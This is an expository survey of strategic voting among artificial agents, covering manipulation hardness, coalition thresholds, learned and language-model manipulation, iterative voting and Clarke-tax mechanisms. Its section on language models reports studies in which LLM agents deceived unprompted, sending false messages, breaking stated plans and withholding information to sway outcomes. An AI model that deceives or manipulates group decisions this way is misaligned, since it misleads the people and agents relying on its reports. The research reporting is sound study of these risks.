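### Why hardness means little with few options

NP-hardness describes how the work grows as the number of options increases. With *m* options there are *m*! possible rankings, so a manipulator can try them all if *m* is small. The times below assume a program that tests a million ballots a second.

| Options | Possible ballots | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | About a tenth of a millisecond |
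| 10 | 3.6 million | 4 seconds |
| 15 | 1.3 trillion | 15 days |
| 20 | 2.4 quintillion | 77,000 years |

A short list of options does little to prevent manipulation by coalitions either. If the members' ballots count equally, only the number of members casting each ranking matters, so a coalition of ten agents ranking three plans has just 3,003 combinations to check. With unequal weights, the problem can be NP-hard even for a few options, because the coalition may have to split its members into groups of exactly equal weight. But this splitting problem is quick to solve when the weights are small whole numbers.

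Even with many options, manipulation can be hard to compute in the worst case and easy in most others. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged this and conceded that good shortcuts would make computational hardness a weaker defense in practice. Davies and colleagues' results show that such shortcuts exist for the Borda rule. Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, add that software agents feel no moral duty to vote honestly.

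### How often a false ballot helps

Hardness could still protect a vote if profiles that allow manipulation were extremely rare. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved that they cannot be too rare under any neutral rule with at least four options, unless it is very close to a dictatorship. Suppose each agent's ranking is random, with all rankings equally likely. The probability that at least one agent can gain from a false ballot is then at least

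ε² / (10⁴ *n*³ *q*³⁰)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *n* is the number of agents.
- *q* is the number of options.
- ε is the rule's distance from dictatorship. It is the smallest share of profiles in which the winner would have to change for the outcome to depend on only one agent.

The bound falls as *n* and *q* grow, but only as a fixed power of each, whereas the number of possible ballots grows much faster. The proof shows that in at least this share of profiles, a manipulator can succeed by rearranging only four neighbouring options on its ballot. A program that tried such rearrangements at random on random profiles would therefore succeed after a number of attempts that grows only polynomially in *n* and *q*. Isaksson and colleagues conclude from this that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely".

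However, the bound is useless as an estimate of how often manipulation is possible. Suppose three agents use plurality to choose among four plans, and agent 1's favourite wins if all three name different plans. The rule differs from a dictatorship of agent 1 only when the other two agree on another plan, so ε is 3/16 and the bound is about 10⁻²⁵. Another bound in the same paper, stronger for fewer than twenty options, gives about one in 3.6 billion.

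The true figure for this example is 28%. Nobody can gain when two agents name the same plan. The three favourites all differ in 3/8 of profiles. In these profiles, agent 2 can gain by voting for agent 3's favourite if it prefers that plan to agent 1's, which has a probability of 1/2. Agent 3 has the same chance to gain by voting for agent 2's favourite, so at least one of them can gain in 3/4 of these profiles. The share of all profiles is therefore 3/4 × 3/8 = 9/32, or 28%.

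A single agent can manipulate the vote less often in a larger group. Friedgut and colleagues note that under plurality, the share of profiles that any single agent can manipulate falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of agents. Roughly, a group four times as large has at most half the share.

They also gave three reasons why the result of Isaksson and colleagues does not rule out computational protection. Real preferences are not uniformly random, the theorem covers only neutral rules, and perhaps only a few agents can manipulate. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) has since removed the restriction to neutral rules, but the other two reasons still stand. The extension matters for teams of agents because a rule that breaks ties in a fixed order or excludes unsafe plans is not neutral. Mossel and Rácz's bound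 is even smaller, but they did not try to make it tight.

### Coalitions and shared preferences

A coalition can manipulate votes that a single agent cannot, and copies of one program can coordinate easily. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, calls a profile manipulable if a group of voters of any size could change the winner to one they all prefer by changing their ballots while everyone else votes sincerely.

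In Durand's model, each voter adopts one shared ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Each voting rule has a threshold value of θ, below which nearly every profile in a large group is manipulable and above which almost none is. A rule with a lower threshold is therefore more resistant to manipulation.

| Rule | Threshold with 3 options | With 5 options | With 10 options |
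|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Nanson, Kemeny, Dodgson | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| Plurality | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Black | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Borda | 25% | 50% | 73% |

Copeland has the same threshold as Black's rule when there are at least five options.

The 14% for minimax is exactly one seventh. To see why, let A be the first plan in the shared ranking, and suppose the agents who prefer B to A want to make B win. They already rank B above A, so they cannot improve B's result in that comparison. They can succeed only if they rank a third plan C above A and this makes A lose to C by more than B loses to A.

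The share of agents who prefer B to A is (1 − θ)/2. Only the agents who rank A above both B and C will still support A against C. These are everyone with the shared ranking and a third of the rest, a share of θ + (1 − θ)/3. The coalition fails if that share exceeds (1 − θ)/2, which happens when θ > 1/7. Under Black's rule, the coalition only has to make A lose to C, by any margin. To prevent that, A's remaining support must exceed one half, which requires θ > 1/4.

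Instant runoff has a threshold of zero because it eliminates the option with the fewest first places in each round. In a large group with even a slight shared leaning, A has more first places than the average option, whichever options remain. While B remains, the agents whose ballots count for A prefer A to B, so they have no reason to join the coalition. A therefore stays above average and cannot come last. Instant runoff still violates monotonicity.

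Durand tested the model on profiles from Netflix ratings and from political elections collected by FairVote. The two sets differed greatly in how many profiles were manipulable, but the model predicted the order of the rules well in both. It was less accurate for a few rules outside the table. Rules with the same threshold behaved alike. For example, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze differed by less than half a percentage point. Instant runoff was manipulable in fewer than 12% of the Netflix profiles, whatever the number of candidates.

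These results are less informative about small teams, because the smallest elections in the data had 1,000 voters and the change at the threshold is gradual when there are only a few agents. They also show only that a successful coalition exists, not that its members could find each other and learn how the others will vote.

### Networks that learn to manipulate

Holliday and colleagues studied whether a program can learn to manipulate a vote without seeing the other ballots. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 different sizes. Each network acted as one voter in a committee of 5 to 21 members choosing among 3 to 6 candidates, and all the other members voted sincerely. They tested eight voting rules: plurality, Borda, instant runoff, Black, minimax, Nanson, Split Cycle, and Stable Voting, a version of Split Cycle that produces fewer ties.

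A network received its own voter's utility for each candidate and one of six kinds of information about the whole electorate:

- the number of first places for each candidate
- the order of the candidates by first places
- the winner of each pairwise comparison
- the margin of each pairwise comparison
- the order of those margins from smallest to largest
- the candidate or candidates who would win if everyone voted sincerely

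The network then rated every possible ranking and submitted the one it rated highest. It learned from examples labelled with the best ballots. Holliday and colleagues measured success by the average gain over sincere voting, as a share of the difference in utility between the voter's favourite and least favourite candidates. They compared this with the gain of an ideal manipulator that knew every ballot.

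The table summarises the results. The preferences came from three models: independent random utilities, rankings clustered around a common one, and positions on a two-dimensional map.

| Rule | How well the networks manipulated it |
|---|---|
| Borda | Highly manipulable, even by small networks that knew only who won each pairwise comparison |
| Plurality | Highly manipulable, and the order of the candidates by first places was enough |
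| Black | Also vulnerable, because it uses Borda when there is no Condorcet winner |
| Nanson | Some gain in the first two preference models, none on the map |
| Stable Voting | Barely manipulable with 11 voters, more so with 10 |
| Instant runoff | Little gain from limited information |
| Minimax and Split Cycle | The least manipulable overall, with no gain on the map |

Borda is easy to exploit because a voter can often help their favorite candidate win by ranking its strongest rival last. With six candidates, moving the rival from second place to last lowers its score by four points. The voter needs to know who the rival is, but not how the other voters have ranked every candidate.

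Instant runoff was more manipulable than some other rules for the ideal manipulator, but the networks gained little. A likely reason is that a false ballot works by changing which candidate is eliminated, and its effect depends on where that candidate's votes go, which none of the six kinds of information fully reveals. Even so, networks that knew only the sincere winners achieved 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain.

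With the same information, networks gained almost no utility, or lost some, under minimax and Split Cycle. When there is a Condorcet winner, a manipulator can change the result under these rules only by creating a majority cycle. A single ballot can do this only when a pairwise comparison is very close, and Holliday and colleagues found that such chances were rare and hard to learn to exploit on the map.

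Computational hardness poorly predicted which rules resisted learned manipulation. Nanson's rule is NP-hard for a single voter to manipulate, but networks learned to exploit it in two of the three preference models. Minimax was among the most resistant rules, even though manipulating it is computationally easy for a single voter. In small groups, resistance seems to depend less on hardness than on how often a false ballot helps and how much a voter must know to find one.

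With six candidates, knowing only the first-place counts barely helped a manipulator under any rule except plurality. Knowing who won each pairwise comparison was enough to gain under all eight rules in the first two preference models. A group that wants to discourage manipulation should therefore be careful about publishing pairwise results from polls or earlier votes.

These experiments had only one manipulator, and the outcome can be very different if everyone runs the same routine. Faliszewski and Procaccia give an example with 209 voters using Borda:

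| Number of voters | Sincere ballot | False ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 104 | X, Y, Z | X, Z, Y |
| 98 | Y, X, Z | Y, Z, X |
| 7 | Z, Y, X | None |

If everyone votes sincerely, Y beats X by 307 points to 306. One supporter of X can create a tie by moving Y to last place. But if all supporters of X and Y rank the other group's candidate last, Z wins with 216 points, although 202 of the 209 voters like it least.

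In *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki (2026) trained all the voters at the same time to vote strategically. The elections used approval ballots to choose several winners, with up to 40 voters and 20 candidates. In cases designed to allow manipulation, voters who knew each other's preferences learned to manipulate, often by not approving their own favourite. When preferences were private, voters settled on approving their top few candidates. This was consistent with their true rankings, but they usually approved fewer candidates than would have been best for the group. Requiring each voter to approve a minimum number of candidates, set at 40% of the number of winners, improved total welfare in about half of 576 experiments and reduced it in 3%.

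### Can language models manipulate a vote?

A language model might manipulate a vote without special training, since it can read the rule and reason about the ballots. But even if it can find a false ballot that would get it a better outcome, it may not cast that ballot unless told to.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that can test both. It contains 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options, under plurality, Borda, approval, instant runoff and Copeland. The model is given its assigned preferences, the rule and the other four ballots. A program tries every ballot the model could cast to determine whether any false ballot would help and, if so, which is best. A false ballot would help in exactly half of the elections.

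The model votes in each election once under each of four instructions: to vote sincerely, to get the best achievable winner, to remember that honesty is important, and to act as a voting expert. If it casts false ballots only when told to get the best winner, it can manipulate but does not do so by default.

The benchmark uses five measures. A voter that picks valid ballots at random provides a baseline:

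| Measure | Meaning | Random voter |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate | Share of manipulable elections in which the voter gets a better winner | 22% |
| Optimal rate | Share of manipulable elections in which it gets the best achievable winner | 21% |
| Near-miss rate | Share of manipulable elections in which it casts a false ballot without gaining | 71% |
| False manipulation rate | Share of the other elections in which it casts a false ballot anyway | 93% |
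| Invalid ballot rate | Share of all elections in which its ballot is unusable | 0% |

The paper gives no results for language models, and published results on this task still seem to be lacking. Without the random baseline, a model that found a better winner in a fifth of the manipulable elections might look strategic when it was only choosing at random.

The baseline also shows that instant runoff's protection against manipulation depends heavily on ballot secrecy. In manipulable elections, a random ballot improved the outcome for the manipulator 30% of the time under instant runoff but only 13% under Borda. When an opportunity exists and the manipulator knows all the ballots, instant runoff is no harder than Borda to exploit by trial and error.

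The benchmark limits each answer to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which leaves a model little room to reason in writing. An agent that can run code has a much easier task because, with five options, it can write a short program to test all 120 rankings, as the benchmark does. Such an agent can almost certainly manipulate a small vote if it knows the other ballots.

### Would they do so without being told?

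The best evidence about whether agents are willing to manipulate comes from the messages they send rather than the ballots they cast. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed agents running on GPT-5.4 in a simulated settlement where they gathered resources and could talk freely. The agents had shared goals, competing goals or a mixture, and their instructions never mentioned deception or strategy.

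| Agents' goals | Share of messages that were deceptive |
|---|---|
| Shared | 28.7% |
| Competing | 21.7% |
| Mixed | 19.3% |

The gap in deception rates between agents with shared goals and agents with competing goals was much wider per opportunity to deceive than per message, because competing agents withdrew from the conversation and hoarded resources. Rounds with unplanned deception outnumbered rounds with planned deception by about four to one when goals were shared, and the ratio was reversed when goals competed. Competing goals therefore seem to make deception more deliberate, even if they don't make false messages more common.

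Agents in other experiments also made false statements without being asked to. In a game about managing natural resources, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents said they would do on the next turn with what they did. Their statements were false 44% of the time when they were not permitted to lie, and 65% when they were. Some of the false statements may have been changes of mind rather than lies. Most of the increase came from agents that announced an attack on one target and then attacked another.

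Language models can be willing to deceive without being good at it. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studied models that bid against each other and found that they deceived frequently by default. Explicit permission made them deceive more but did not help them win. A voter like this would have a high false manipulation rate, because it would misreport its preferences, misleading the group, without getting a better outcome for itself.

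None of these experiments involved a vote, so they cannot show how often language models would cast false ballots. A ballot has a fixed format and often comes with an instruction to rank the options honestly, which might make lying less likely. But an agent can also influence a vote without casting a false ballot. In Shi and colleagues' simulation, 61% to 93% of the rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message, because the agents withheld information instead. In the warehouse, a robot that kept the idea of the spare bay to itself could send the object to the dumpster even if every robot voted honestly.

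## Repeated voting among agents that revise their ballots

Artificial agents can easily vote again, so a group need not treat its first ballots as final. In *iterative voting*, the agents cast ballots and receive the tally and the tentative winner. They may change their ballots, one agent at a time, until no agent makes a further change. The group then carries out the winning plan.

Suppose the twenty warehouse robots use plurality in this way. Plan A leads with nine votes, B has eight and C has three. If ties go to B, one of C's supporters switches to B, and B wins the nine-nine tie. The process then stops because the robots have reached a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of ballots from which no agent can get a result it prefers by changing its own ballot alone. If ties go to A instead, no robot switches, because two of C's supporters would have to switch at once to elect B.

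### Why plurality stops

Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2010), in *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting*, proved that repeated plurality voting always reaches an equilibrium if a fixed order of the plans breaks ties, all votes have equal weight, and an agent that changes its ballot votes for its favourite among the plans that its vote can make win. Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2016), in *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting*, relaxed the last condition to allow any *direct reply*, which is a vote that makes a plan win that the agent prefers to the current winner.

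The proof, for *n* agents and *m* plans, begins with an agent that switches its vote from a losing plan L to a plan that then wins. Each plan's score here includes its place in the tie-breaking order.

1. After the change, at least two plans, the old winner and the new one, have at least the old winning score.
2. From then on, there are always two plans with at least that score, or one with a vote more. A later agent can take a vote from only one plan, and the plan it moves to must beat all the others.
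3. L has lost a vote, and regaining it would only return L to the score with which it was losing. No single vote can make L win, so no agent will move to it again.
4. Agents can therefore only leave L, at most *n* times. Over all the plans, agents leave a losing plan at most *mn* times.
5. An agent may also leave the winning plan for one it likes better. It can do this at most *m* − 1 times in a row, because each move takes it to a plan it ranks higher.

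The agents change their ballots at most *m*²*n*² times in total. If they start from sincere ballots and always make their best direct reply, no agent switches its vote away from a winning plan, and the limit falls to *mn*, which is sixty for the warehouse robots.

The process can loop if agents make indirect replies. Suppose two agents vote alongside a fixed vote for A, and ties go to the alphabetically first plan. Agent 1 ranks A over B over C, and agent 2 ranks C over B over A.

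| Agent 1 votes for | Agent 2 votes for | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| B | C | A |
| B | B | B |
| C | B | A |
| C | C | C |

Agent 1 then returns to B and the loop begins again. Both times, agent 1 restores A's lead by switching its vote from the winning plan to a third plan. If it voted for A instead, the process would stop. *Plurality Voting under Uncertainty* (2014) concludes that termination depends on agents voting for the plan they are promoting, and that they need not pick the best available reply. It also proves that the process stops when agents are unsure of the exact scores and move one at a time, and only when a change might help them and cannot hurt them.

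Unequal weights can cause loops even with direct replies. In an example by Meir and colleagues, three agents have one, two and three votes each, and the lead passes from A to D, C, B, C, B and back to A. A fleet owner that gives larger robots more votes would therefore lose the guarantee that voting settles. Random tie-breaking also limits this guarantee, which then holds only if the agents start from sincere ballots and use best replies.

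A designer may make agents prefer honesty so that their ballots are more informative, but this preference can also prevent the voting from ending. Meir and colleagues considered agents that return to their true favourite whenever their ballot makes no difference to the result. Two such agents can keep changing their ballots forever, even when voting starts from sincere ballots.

### A loop under Borda

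Lev and Rosenschein (2012) showed in *Convergence of Iterative Voting* that repeated Borda voting can loop with two agents and four plans. Agent 1 prefers the plans in the order A, B, C, D, and agent 2 prefers them in the order C, D, B, A. Both start with sincere ballots, and a first place is worth three points.

| Step | Agent 1's ballot | Agent 2's ballot | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
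| Start | A, B, C, D | C, D, B, A | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | C |
| Agent 1 changes | B, A, D, C | C, D, B, A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | B |
| Agent 2 changes | B, A, D, C | D, C, A, B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | D |
| Agent 1 changes | A, B, C, D | D, C, A, B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | A |
| Agent 2 changes | A, B, C, D | C, D, B, A | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | C |

Each change gives the agent that makes it a result it prefers, because agent 1 prefers B to C and A to D, and agent 2 prefers D to B and C to A. The last row repeats the first.

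The winner always has four points and no other plan has more than three, so the loop never produces a tie for first place. Lev and Rosenschein conclude that Borda can loop under any tie-breaking rule, even when agents make their best replies. But the first two changes are best replies only if a four-way tie would go to B or D. If it went to A, agent 1 could create that tie by voting A, B, D, C and elect its favourite at once.

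Veto shares plurality's guarantee that voting eventually stops. Each agent rejects one plan, and the plan with the fewest rejections wins. Lev and Rosenschein proved that the process stops if ties are broken in a fixed order and agents always respond by rejecting the current winner. Instant runoff, Copeland, minimax and ranked pairs can all loop, even when agents start with sincere ballots and make best replies. Meir and colleagues report that simulations nearly always stop, so loops may be rare in practice.

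### Whether repetition improves the outcome

Agents may stop revising their ballots and still end up with a bad plan. *How Bad Is Selfish Voting?* (Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2013) compares the plan that wins on sincere ballots with the worst plan that agents could reach by best replies starting from those ballots. It judges each plan by the score the voting rule gives it on the sincere ballots.

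| Rule | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Plurality | The final winner has at most one sincere vote fewer than the sincere winner |
| Veto, four or more plans | The ratio of the two scores can grow at least in proportion to the number of plans |
| Borda, four or more plans | The ratio can grow at least in proportion to the number of agents |

Plurality does well because a plan that starts two votes behind can never win. But the number of agents that rank a plan first is a crude measure of its quality, as plan A's lead in the warehouse example shows.

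Kavner and Xia (2021), in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, therefore gave each agent a value *u*ₖ for its *k*th choice and added up the values. By this measure, repeated plurality can do serious harm. Their construction gives the following profile for twenty robots:

| Number of robots | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | A | C |
| 4 | C | B | A |
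| 2 | C | A | B |

A and B tie with seven votes each, and A wins the tie. C's supporters then switch one by one to whichever of A and B they prefer. Most of them prefer B, so B wins. If first, second and third choices are worth 2, 1 and 0, the group's total falls from 23 to 18. With 200 robots in nearly the same proportions, it falls by 65. In general, with *n* agents and *m* options, the worst-case loss is at least (*u*₂ − *u*ₘ)(*n*/*m* − 2), where *u*₂ and *u*ₘ are the values of an agent's second and last choices, so the loss grows in proportion to the size of the group.

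Repeated plurality does better on average than in the worst case. When exactly two plans are close enough for one vote to decide between them, it elects the one that a majority prefers. Kavner and Xia proved that if all rankings are equally likely, repeated voting raises the group's expected total welfare by at least a constant amount, whatever order the agents change their votes in. With *n* agents, a two-way tie has a probability of about 1/√*n*, and the expected gain when one occurs is on the order of √*n*. The product of the two stays roughly constant as the group grows, so the gain per agent becomes tiny.

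Uniformly random rankings are unrealistic, so Kavner and Xia (2024), in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, examined a less even distribution over rankings of three plans, A, B and C. The rankings A, B, C and B, C, A each have probability π₁, which lies between 1/3 and 1/2. The rankings C, B, A and C, A, B split the remaining probability equally. With a large even number of agents, repeated voting raises the expected total if π₁ is below 0.4 and lowers it if π₁ is above. With a large odd number, repeated voting raises the expected total for every π₁ in this range.

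A's supporters rank B second while B's supporters rank A last, so B is usually worth more to the group than A. The result is mixed because repeated voting sometimes replaces A with B and sometimes B with A, and the gains and losses nearly cancel. Since the result depends on whether the number of agents is odd or even, it is weak evidence that repeated voting improves decisions. Kavner and Xia also caution that their model covers only three plans and four of the six possible rankings.

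### When all agents revise at once

Letting agents revise their votes one at a time is slow, so a designer may prefer to have them all respond to the same tally at once. Voting is then no longer guaranteed to stop, even in the simplest cases. Suppose plan C has two fixed votes, agent 1 ranks A over B over C, and agent 2 ranks B over A over C. Each agent first votes for its favourite, so C wins with two votes, while A and B get one each. If ties are broken alphabetically, either agent could defeat C by switching to the other's plan. But if both switch at once, they only swap ballots, and C still wins. As Meir and colleagues point out, this can repeat forever, with the plan both agents like least winning every round.

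Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) found in *Trembling toward Duverger* that simultaneous revision usually works well when there is no near-tie for second place. In their model, each agent supposes that every other ballot has a tiny chance of changing, and casts the ballot that would serve it best in the most likely cases where its vote matters. If agents start with sincere ballots and the second-placed plan leads all lower ones by at least four votes, then after one round every agent supports whichever of the top two plans it prefers, and none wants to change again. With three plans, a lead of two votes is enough.

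The warehouse robots meet this condition because B leads C by eight votes to three. All three of C's supporters switch to B in the same round, and B wins eleven to nine regardless of how the group breaks ties. Robots that took turns and switched only when their own vote changed the result would have left A the winner if ties went to A. A group can therefore do better when its agents consider what others might do than when they move one at a time.

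Near-ties can still produce loops. Weigel and colleagues give an example with six agents in which A, B and C start with two votes each. A's and B's supporters move to C, their common second choice, while C's supporters leave for their second choices. The tally becomes 1, 1, 4. C's supporters then return, and the tally becomes 0, 0, 6. With C so far ahead, A's and B's supporters go back to their favourites, and the three-way tie reappears. In another example, the lead alternates between A and B, so a team that acted on each tally would keep reversing its plan.

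Larger groups can have longer loops. For any odd number ℓ ≥ 3, Weigel and colleagues constructed a case with 3(ℓ + 4) agents in which the tally repeats only every ℓ rounds. With 27 agents, for example, the loop takes five rounds. A monitor that checks only for two alternating tallies would miss it. But if *n* agents draw their preferences independently from a fixed distribution, the probability that one round is not enough falls at least as fast as 1/√*n*, so this is more of a concern for small teams.

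### Agents that learn how to vote

Agents can also learn how to vote by trial and error over many elections, without a model of the rule or of the other voters, rather than calculating their replies from the tally like the agents described so far. In *Learning Agents for Iterative Voting*, Airiau, Grandi and Perotto (2017) simulated agents that vote repeatedly by plurality and receive a reward that depends on the winner. The agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program comes to favour actions that have earned it higher rewards. The groups learned to make choices comparable in quality to those of well-known voting rules.

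*Consensus-based Participatory Budgeting for Legitimacy* (2023) applies the idea to residents who vote on which public projects a city should fund. Each simulated voter chooses among bundles of projects that fit the budget and estimates how rewarding each bundle is. After each round, it updates these estimates using its own reward and information about other voters' choices. The voters pursue their own interests, but exchanging information pushes them towards a compromise.

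*Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) modeled two participatory budgeting elections with learning agents and found that shifting votes to cheaper projects could make the result fairer and more satisfying. This advice depends on the agents correctly modeling how voters form preferences. The approval-voting experiments of Bürgermeister and colleagues also showed that learning doesn't guarantee a good compromise.

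Agents that learn must also adapt to one another's changing behaviour. Meir and colleagues note that whether learning converges is closely linked to whether agents that revise one at a time can reach an equilibrium. They proved that under plurality with equal weights and random tie-breaking, some sequence of direct replies leads to an equilibrium from any set of ballots, though other sequences may loop. Borda lacks this property, at least with two agents, so it is riskier for agents that learn.

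### Protocols that make the process stop

The simplest safeguard is to let only one agent revise at a time, for instance by passing a token like the baton in Torreño and colleagues' planning system. If the vote uses plurality, equal weights and a fixed order for breaking ties, the server that counts the votes can also accept a change only when it moves a vote from a losing plan to one that wins as a result. The server can check this without knowing the agents' preferences. The first four steps of the proof do not depend on preferences either, so the process must stop within *mn* changes even if some agents are faulty or want to prolong it.

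Whoever decides which agent moves next may still control the outcome. Kavner and Xia give an example with nine agents:

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |

Plans A, B and C have three votes each, and A wins the tie. If one of C's supporters moves first, it switches to B, and the process stops with B as the winner. If one of the two agents in the second row moves first, it switches to C, and C wins in the end. Six of the nine agents prefer C to B, but a scheduler that favours B can make it win by choosing which agent moves first. An unpredictable random order removes this control.

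A group can avoid repeated rounds of messages by collecting full rankings once and having the server simulate the ballot changes in a fixed order. Meir and colleagues propose using this simulation as a voting rule. It stops under the same conditions as live voting, but agents can still gain by submitting false rankings.

If a rule doesn't guarantee that voting will settle, the group needs a limit on the number of rounds, and that limit can affect the winner, as it can with an agenda. In the Borda loop, each of the four plans wins at some step, so an agent that knows the deadline can try to time its last change. A server that detects a repeated set of ballots could instead count the sincere ballots, but an agent that likes the sincere winner would then have a reason to cause a loop.

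## Payments that make truthful reports pay

An agent can exaggerate its preferences on a score ballot without penalty. In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke proposed charging every voter whose report changes the outcome. This charge, called the Clarke tax, is one way to avoid the limits that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem places on voting rules.

Earlier, the score ballots of three agents were open to manipulation. If we treat their scores as amounts in cents, Plan B wins by 24 to 21.

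| Agent | Value of A | Value of B | Others' total for A | Others' total for B | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 14 | 18 | 0 |

Each agent pays the loss its presence causes the others. Without agent 2, the group would choose A, which is worth 17 cents to the other two agents. They get only 14 cents from B, so agent 2 pays 3 cents. Agents 1 and 3 pay nothing, because B would still win if either one were absent.

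Agent 1 can still make A win by cutting its score for B to zero, but the others would then lose 16 − 11 = 5 cents, and agent 1 would have to pay that amount. It would be left with 10 − 5 = 5 cents, whereas an honest report gives it plan B, worth 8 cents, with no payment.

### Why the truth is the best report

Let *v*ᵢ(*a*) be the true value of plan *a* to agent *i*, and let *S*₋ᵢ(*a*) be the total value that the other agents report for it. If the group chooses plan *a*, agent *i* pays

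*p*ᵢ = max *S*₋ᵢ − *S*₋ᵢ(*a*)

where max *S*₋ᵢ is the highest total that any plan gets from the other agents. After paying, agent *i* is left with

*v*ᵢ(*a*) − *p*ᵢ = [*v*ᵢ(*a*) + *S*₋ᵢ(*a*)] − max *S*₋ᵢ

Agent *i* cannot affect the last term, which depends only on the others' reports, so it wants the plan with the largest sum in brackets. The group chooses the plan with the highest total of reported values, so if agent *i* reports its true values, the group picks the plan that agent *i* wants. No false report can do better, even if the other agents are lying.

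The argument still works if we replace max *S*₋ᵢ with any other amount that agent *i* cannot influence. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* describes the resulting family of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms. The oldest member is William Vickrey's 1961 auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. When a buyer is choosing among sellers, the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. In the telephone example, with bids of 18, 20 and 23 cents, the seller that bid 18 cents wins and receives 20.

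Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, cite their earlier proof that any mechanism is essentially a VCG mechanism if it always picks the plan with the highest total value and makes truth each agent's best report.

The proof assumes that each agent weighs payments one for one against the value of a plan, and that the group actually finds the plan with the highest total.

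### The blocks-world vote

In a history of early research at Hebrew University, Rosenschein describes the block-moving agents as the first use of VCG mechanisms in AI. When the agents reported honestly, a compromise won the vote. They chose among six candidate states, but the table omits states 5 and 6 because they affect neither the winner nor the tax.

| Agent | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
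|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

State 3 wins, and nobody pays. Without agent 1, for example, state 3 would tie with states 2 and 4 at five, so including agent 1 does not make the others worse off as a group.

These worths come from the subtler of the two measures described earlier, which Ephrati and Rosenschein call future cost. They also tried a third, partial satisfaction. The three compare as follows:

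| Method | Worth of a state | Winner | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | The goal's full value if the state meets the whole goal, otherwise zero | State 4 | Agent 3 pays 3 |
| Partial satisfaction | The goal's value times the share of its conditions that the state meets | State 4 | Agent 3 pays 1.5 |
| Future cost | The goal's value minus the cost of the moves still needed | State 3 | None |

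Valuing a state by partial satisfaction of the goal can mislead an agent. Agent 2 wants block W on block G and block R on W. State 1 already has R on W, so this method gives it half the goal's value, or 1.5. But the agent would have to take R off to move W onto G. The future-cost method accounts for this and gives the state a worth of zero. It can also produce negative worths. Agent 3 needs four moves from the starting position but five from state 1, so it values state 1 at −1.

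The future-cost method also has a weakness. State 3 is one move from each agent's goal, but the goals conflict, so the agents cannot all make that last move and keep the result. Ephrati and Rosenschein suggest tossing a coin to decide which agent may finish its goal, so the total of 6 includes savings that two of the agents may never realise.

The method also affects which candidates should be on the list. The program that generates the list can shorten it by dropping any state that is at least as costly as another state for every agent and more costly for at least one. Under future cost, this removes state 5 because state 4 is better. The equivalent test for partial satisfaction drops a state if another state meets all the same conditions and more. This would remove state 3, the compromise, before the vote.

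The truthfulness proof applies only once the list of candidates is fixed. Ephrati and Rosenschein argue that agents should also give their true goals to the program that generates the list. Adding false conditions might rule out a useful compromise, and leaving out real ones might produce a list in which no candidate meets the agent's whole goal. This is good reason to think that lying is risky, but it does not show that lying never benefits the agent.

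The Clarke tax is harder to apply when agents vote on one joint action at a time, as in Ephrati and Rosenschein's *Multi-Agent Planning as a Dynamic Search for Social Consensus* (1993). The value of a first move depends on the moves that follow, so an agent has to predict later votes before it can report a value. It may also gain from a false report now if that changes a later vote, a possibility not ruled out by the proof that truthful reports are best in a single vote.

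### Money that must leave the group

The tax gives agents a reason to be honest only if they don't get the money back. If the three agents in the blocks world split it equally, agent 1 can profit by raising its report for state 1 from 2 to 5 and lowering its report for state 3 from 1 to −2.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's false report | 5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
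| New total | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

States 2 and 4 now tie, and Ephrati and Rosenschein let state 2 win. Agents 2 and 3 each pay 2, for a total tax of 4. Without agent 2, for example, the others could have had state 1, with a reported total of 4, but state 2 gives them only 2. Agent 1 pays nothing. The winning state is worth 0 to it instead of 1, but it receives a third of the tax, or 4/3, so it gains 1/3. The group's true total falls from 6 to 5. If state 4 won the tie instead, agent 3 would pay the whole tax of 4, and agent 1 would gain the same amount.

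The group can return some of the money without weakening the incentive to report truthfully if each agent's rebate depends only on the other agents' reports. For example, it could give each of *n* agents one *n*th of the tax that the others would have paid if that agent had not voted. In the vote between plans A and B, this returns 1 of the 3 cents. But in the honest blocks-world vote, where nobody paid any tax, the same formula would pay out 2 units, so the group would need money from elsewhere.

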